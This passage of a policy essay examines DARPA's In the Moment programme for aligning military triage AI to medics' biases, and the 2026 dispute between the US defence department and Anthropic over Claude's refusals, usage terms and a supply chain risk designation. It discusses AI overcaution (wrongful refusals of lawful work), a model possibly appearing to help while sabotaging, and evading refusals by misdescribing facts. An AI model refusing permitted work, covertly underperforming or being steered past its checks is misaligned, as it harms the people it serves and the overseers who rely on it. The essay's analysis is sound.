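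People can also be easier to mislead when a machine reasons in a way that is familiar to them. *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) warns that explanations matched to a person's own criteria can steer her decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that an AI that serves human goals will often need to estimate how much people overtrust it and correct them if necessary. A machine designed that way would sometimes discourage delegation, whereas In the Moment counts more delegation as success.

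### The order of treatment

Affiliation focus also raises a legal problem. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 states that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The rule protects wounded enemy soldiers as well as a medic's own side. A machine that sent a medic to a comrade with a broken wrist before a prisoner who was bleeding to death would be helping her break the rule, however well it matched her profile.

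Merit focus also conflicts with the rule. A soldier who laid a mine may be morally responsible for everyone's injuries, including his own, but that is not a medical reason to treat him last. The other two attributes conflict less, because the rule on treatment order does not specify how much danger a medic must accept or when she should look for more casualties.

Military medics often feel pressure to favour their own side. *Military Healthcare Ethics* calls this conflict between duties to patients and to the armed forces "dual loyalty". It cites an argument that military health professionals must keep the same ethics as their civilian peers.

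An army can measure a bias without approving of it. One that wanted to reduce favouritism among its medics would first need to find out how common it was, and the attribute questions could help. The objection applies to a machine that acts on the bias.

DARPA would first reply that the programme deals only with disputed cases. The agency says it is interested in decisions on which experts often disagree, not in tasks with "a clear right or wrong answer". When two patients need help equally urgently, the medic has no medical reason to choose either one first but still has to start with one of them. A profile could then break the tie. A critic might answer that unit membership is still not a medical reason, and that tossing a coin would be fairer.

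This reply works only if the researchers leave out cases that medical need already settles. The robber and the clerk are in equally serious condition, so medical need doesn't settle that case. It does settle the case of the thief and the person who tried to stop him, because the thief is more badly hurt. The Geneva rule may not apply to a street crime, but under the same principle the thief would be treated first, assuming treatment can help him. Experts may disagree about such a case even though the principle is clear, because some are wrong or willing to depart from it. A panel of doctors and military lawyers could screen the cases before anyone used them to steer a machine.

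The programme's other reply is that its alignment is adjustable. McVay and colleagues contrast a single, fixed set of values with "dynamic, pluralistic, context-specific alignability". An army could set affiliation focus and merit focus to zero for every machine and let medics adjust only the other two attributes. Medics who favour their own units might then trust the machine a little less, but the weak correlation suggests that the average loss of trust would be small. That loss seems acceptable in exchange for a machine that follows the rule.

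But an adjustable setting can also be misused. Hu and colleagues warn that malicious users could steer models towards harmful aims by similar methods. A commander who wanted his own soldiers treated first could change the machine's setting without retraining it. Adjustability therefore answers the objection only if the army limits the permitted settings and checks that nobody has changed them.

### Delegation without a human in the loop

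DARPA originally planned to study small military units in the first phase and mass casualties in the second, and has since added cyber defence. Kitware says the second phase began in April 2025 and aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation", in which a machine decides without a person reviewing each choice. The target for delegation to aligned machines rather than baseline ones rose from 60 to 85 per cent, the figure McVay and colleagues report for triage.

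In August 2025, DARPA used its *SBIR* call to ask small businesses for ways to predict how individuals will make difficult decisions and when they will delegate them. The agency hopes the results will lead to systems that can work "with, for, or in place of" human decision-makers. In 2023, Turek expected the research to support both fully automated systems and systems that a person could override.

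Cyber defence also involves difficult choices between priorities. Suppose an intruder has entered the network an army uses to schedule ammunition deliveries. Disconnecting the network would stop the intruder from stealing information but also stop the deliveries. One defender might disconnect it at once, while another might keep it running and try to isolate the intruder. Kitware describes this as a trade-off between confidentiality, integrity (keeping data free from tampering) and availability.

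There is a reasonable case for removing the human from some of these decisions. An attack may spread faster than a person can respond. Defenders can often reconnect a network later, whereas a medic cannot undo a delay in treating a patient. And no rule as clear as the one on the order of treatment forbids defenders from putting availability before confidentiality.

However, the triage results may not carry over to this work. Affiliation focus and merit focus have no obvious equivalent when the choice is between two network settings, so researchers will probably need other attributes. According to DARPA's programme page, *In the Moment*, a theory that predicts delegation across domains is a goal rather than an achievement. The page now calls the machines "super intelligence", but the systems in McVay and colleagues' evaluation were built on language models such as Mistral and DeepSeek.

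Removing the reviewer also makes a shared bias more dangerous. A defender who habitually underestimates intruders may delegate to a machine because it shares her preference for keeping systems running. The machine would then leave the network connected during an attack that she would also have misjudged, and nobody would be checking its decision.

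## Who decides what values a military AI model holds?

Researchers in DARPA's In the Moment programme adjust a machine's priorities to match a particular medic's. But when an army buys a general-purpose language model, the company that built it has already trained it to favour some kinds of answer over others. In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought in public and in court over how far the company could limit the military's use of them.

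### Training, safeguards and contract terms

A company can use training, technical safeguards and contract terms to influence what its model does for an army. People in the public dispute often conflated the three, although they work differently.

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, and developers then train it further towards the behaviour they want. One method starts with a written statement of values, which Anthropic calls a "constitution". The model drafts several answers to a question, people or another model judge which best fits the statement, and the developers adjust the model to make similar answers more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to answer that way without referring to the statement.

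A technical safeguard is separate software that monitors the model's inputs and outputs and may block a request the model would have answered. Usage terms are promises the customer makes in a contract.

Suppose the officer at the headquarters asks a language model to choose which of 40 vehicles to strike and to send the list straight to the weapons. If the model has been trained to avoid such requests, it may decline or reply by asking who will check the list. A safeguard may block her request before it reaches the model. If only the contract forbids the request, the model will draw up the list, and the department will have broken its agreement.

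Judge Rita Lin explained in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Claude Gov, the version for national security users, differs from the commercial version in all these respects.

| | What it does in Claude Gov | Could it stop a task during an operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model more or less willing to do certain tasks | Yes, if the model refuses |
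| Technical safeguards | Record a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see | No |
| Usage terms | Forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Not by themselves, because Anthropic cannot enforce them technologically |

Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model the department has deployed. It can only train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. A commander's worry that Claude will refuse in the middle of a battle is therefore about how Claude was trained.

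### The January memorandum

Secretary Pete Hegseth set out what the department wanted from its suppliers on 9 January 2026, in a six-page memorandum called *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Under a heading that promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism", the Department of War (2026) redefines "responsible AI" through three orders:

- **Objectivity.** The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". Its AI office had 90 days to create benchmarks for objectivity, which would become a primary criterion for buying models.
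- **Lawful use.** Models must be free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to start putting "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.
- **Existing guidance.** The AI office must bring all the department's current AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

The order on objectivity covers training and the order on lawful use covers contracts, so a supplier could comply with either one alone. Hegseth did not mention the department's five ethical principles for AI. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He also wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to learn how each one behaves.

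It is sensible to require objectivity when a question has a true answer, such as whether a truck is a launcher. A model that distorted its answer for political reasons would be dangerous. But no fact determines how much risk to a family is acceptable to protect soldiers. A model that recommends strikes has to set a limit on that risk, and a benchmark for truthfulness cannot determine what the limit should be. Removing a company's values does not leave a model without values. In Payne's simulated crises, models from three companies differed in how readily they escalated, although all three had the same rules and the same two roles.

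### From contract talks to a blacklist

Before it objected to Anthropic's terms, the department had worked with the company while the two restrictions were in force. It had used Claude Gov since March 2025, granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, Anthropic and the department began discussing a wider deployment, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

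After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in early January, Anthropic asked Palantir, a software contractor, whether Claude had been used in the raid. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that Anthropic called the question routine, while the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Until recently, Claude had been the only model of its kind authorised for classified work. Michael said he wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one". Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used in the operation.

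Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department's other suppliers would never have a veto over it. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

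On 26 February, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the department up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft.

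### Michael's objection to the constitution

Michael gave a different reason in a March interview with CNBC. According to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*, he said Claude had a "different policy preference" built into it, and he pointed to the constitution. He warned that soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armour.

This objection about training combines two possible faults. A model might openly refuse to help design a weapon, but the engineer would know at once and could use something else. Or it might appear to help while doing the work badly, which would be far more dangerous because nobody might notice until the armour failed. The refusals known from the court cases were open. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that they involved threat assessments, classified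 documents and intercepted material that described violence. They are evidence that training can interfere with legitimate work, but not that Claude sabotages it.

The department's arguments have addressed all three kinds of influence. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, which would require technical access. His March interview was about training. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in November he told CNBC the company was still a risk because its terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), which is sympathetic to the department, Anthropic had permitted weapons development.

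The government later dropped the claim about technical access. It also conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the only concern specific to Anthropic was "trust". The department's lawyers argued that the company might secretly train its moral judgments into a model before delivery, whatever the contract said. If that is the fear, Anthropic could not have removed it by signing the department's terms. The department would have to rely on testing, or on moral trust in the people who train the model.

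### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate it |
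| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms |

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that there was "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press story. He based his decision instead on the fact that Anthropic designs and trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which he counted as manipulating it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

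The majority's reading is very broad. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to any developer if the department disliked its models' refusals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges cited Claude's past refusals even though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. They also thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. But the breadth comes partly from Congress, which wrote "any person" and did not require malice.

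The Washington ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in department work, but does not cover the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

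The military went on using Claude after the ban, during the war with Iran, where AI helped to identify potential targets. In September the department expected to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

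### The case for the department

The department's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither chose Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports the administration, argued in a brief to the Washington court that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with accountable officials. It added, according to *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

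Commanders also need to know what their equipment will do. An officer can plan around a radio that doesn't work in valleys, but not around one that fails unpredictably. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's lack of trust in Anthropic, might justify labeling the company a supply risk (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

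A limit that sounds clear in a contract may also be hard to apply in battle. Under Directive 3000.09, a missile defence that fires unless its crew stops it is an autonomous weapon. Somebody must decide whether firing it at an aircraft with a pilot is "lethal autonomous warfare", and it would be absurd for a ship's captain to call a software company to ask. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. If so, the company was asking for something close to a veto, at least in those cases. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

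In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in the two uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The dispute was therefore mainly about who sets the limits. If the department meant what it said, accepting the two restrictions would have constrained it little in the short run, but it would have set a precedent for every other supplier.

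These arguments give the department good reason to buy from another supplier, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. They also favour having several suppliers, which Michael says he wants. They are weaker grounds for a designation that stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, because a contractor who uses Claude to check invoices, for example, gives Anthropic no influence over a battle.

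### The case for the company

Anthropic's most practical argument is that Claude is not reliable enough for these tasks. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the department's operational expertise. An engine maker can similarly warn an air force that its engine may stall above a certain altitude without claiming control of the air war, but the air force can still choose to fly higher in an emergency. A contractual ban removes that choice. Reliability also changes with each new model, and under the proposed terms Anthropic would decide when one was ready.

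The company also claims responsibility for what it builds. If people cannot have moral trust in a machine, they may still have it in its designers, but designers who would sell a system for any purpose do not obviously deserve that trust. An army that wants developers to be honest about a model's limits should be careful about punishing one for disclosing them. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a similar warning from 17 former officials, who told the court that companies cannot promise safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation.

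The third argument is that "lawful" permits too much when the law is out of date. Anthropic told the department that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency may lawfully collect millions of scattered records about where people shop, travel and worship. When analysts had to read the records themselves, most people escaped scrutiny because the analysts lacked the time. A language model could turn the same records into profiles of everyone in a city without breaking any rule on collection.

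The most specific American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote and is now revising. The law of armed conflict also applies, but a promise to stay within the law still leaves the department to set some of the limits itself.

People usually reply that Congress, not a company, should close such gaps, and in principle they are right. A company's terms are a poor substitute for legislation because its owners can change them, or a rival can offer the same service without them. OpenAI agreed to classified work after the talks with Anthropic broke down, and xAI has also agreed to it. But until Congress acts, the only limits available are those a company sets, even though nobody voted for them.

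### Can a machine refuse an unlawful order?

Soldiers must refuse plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but they generally have to carry out lawful ones even when they disagree. Anthropic's two restrictions differ from this duty because they also exclude uses that may be lawful. They are more like the terms on which a civilian agrees to work for an army, since a civilian may decline a job on grounds of conscience.

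A closer counterpart would be a model trained to refuse only what is plainly unlawful. The department's "any lawful use" clause would not obviously forbid such a model, since the clause covers only lawful uses. But a model often has too little information to tell whether an order is lawful. A soldier at the wall can see that the men in front of him have their hands tied, while a model in a data centre has only the information its users and sensors provide, so a commander could get round its refusal by describing the prisoners as armed.

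Even an accurate model would often refuse wrongly, because unlawful orders are rare. Suppose a headquarters makes 100,000 requests in a year and 10 are unlawful. A model that refuses 9 of those 10 and 1 per cent of the lawful requests will wrongly refuse about 1,000 requests. Fewer than one in a hundred of its refusals would be justified. Wrongful refusals during a battle could get soldiers killed.

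Instead of refusing, the model could ask the officer to confirm the facts, record her answer and send the case to a military lawyer. A thousand brief questions a year would be a nuisance, but far less dangerous than a thousand refusals. The officer would also have a reason to take the question seriously if she knew that a lawyer would read her answer.

Copies of a model tend to act alike, so a model that wrongly refuses an order in one headquarters may do so in every headquarters that uses it. But a model that never refuses removes a safeguard, because a government that wants to spy on its opponents or fire on a crowd has usually needed thousands of people to cooperate, and some may refuse. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies.

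The department would worry much less about predictability if it knew beforehand what a model would refuse. Officials and military lawyers could write a short list of plainly unlawful acts, and developers could train models to refuse them. The department could then test whether each new version accepts unlawful requests or refuses lawful ones. Commanders could plan around refusals they had already seen in an exercise.

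This would also leave the choice of values with public officials. But the White House memorandum of June 2026 requires steerable AI, so the refusals would last only as long as the department wanted them. For a machine's refusals to protect people as a soldier's can, Congress would have to put the list into law and someone outside the chain of command would have to check that the models in service still followed it.
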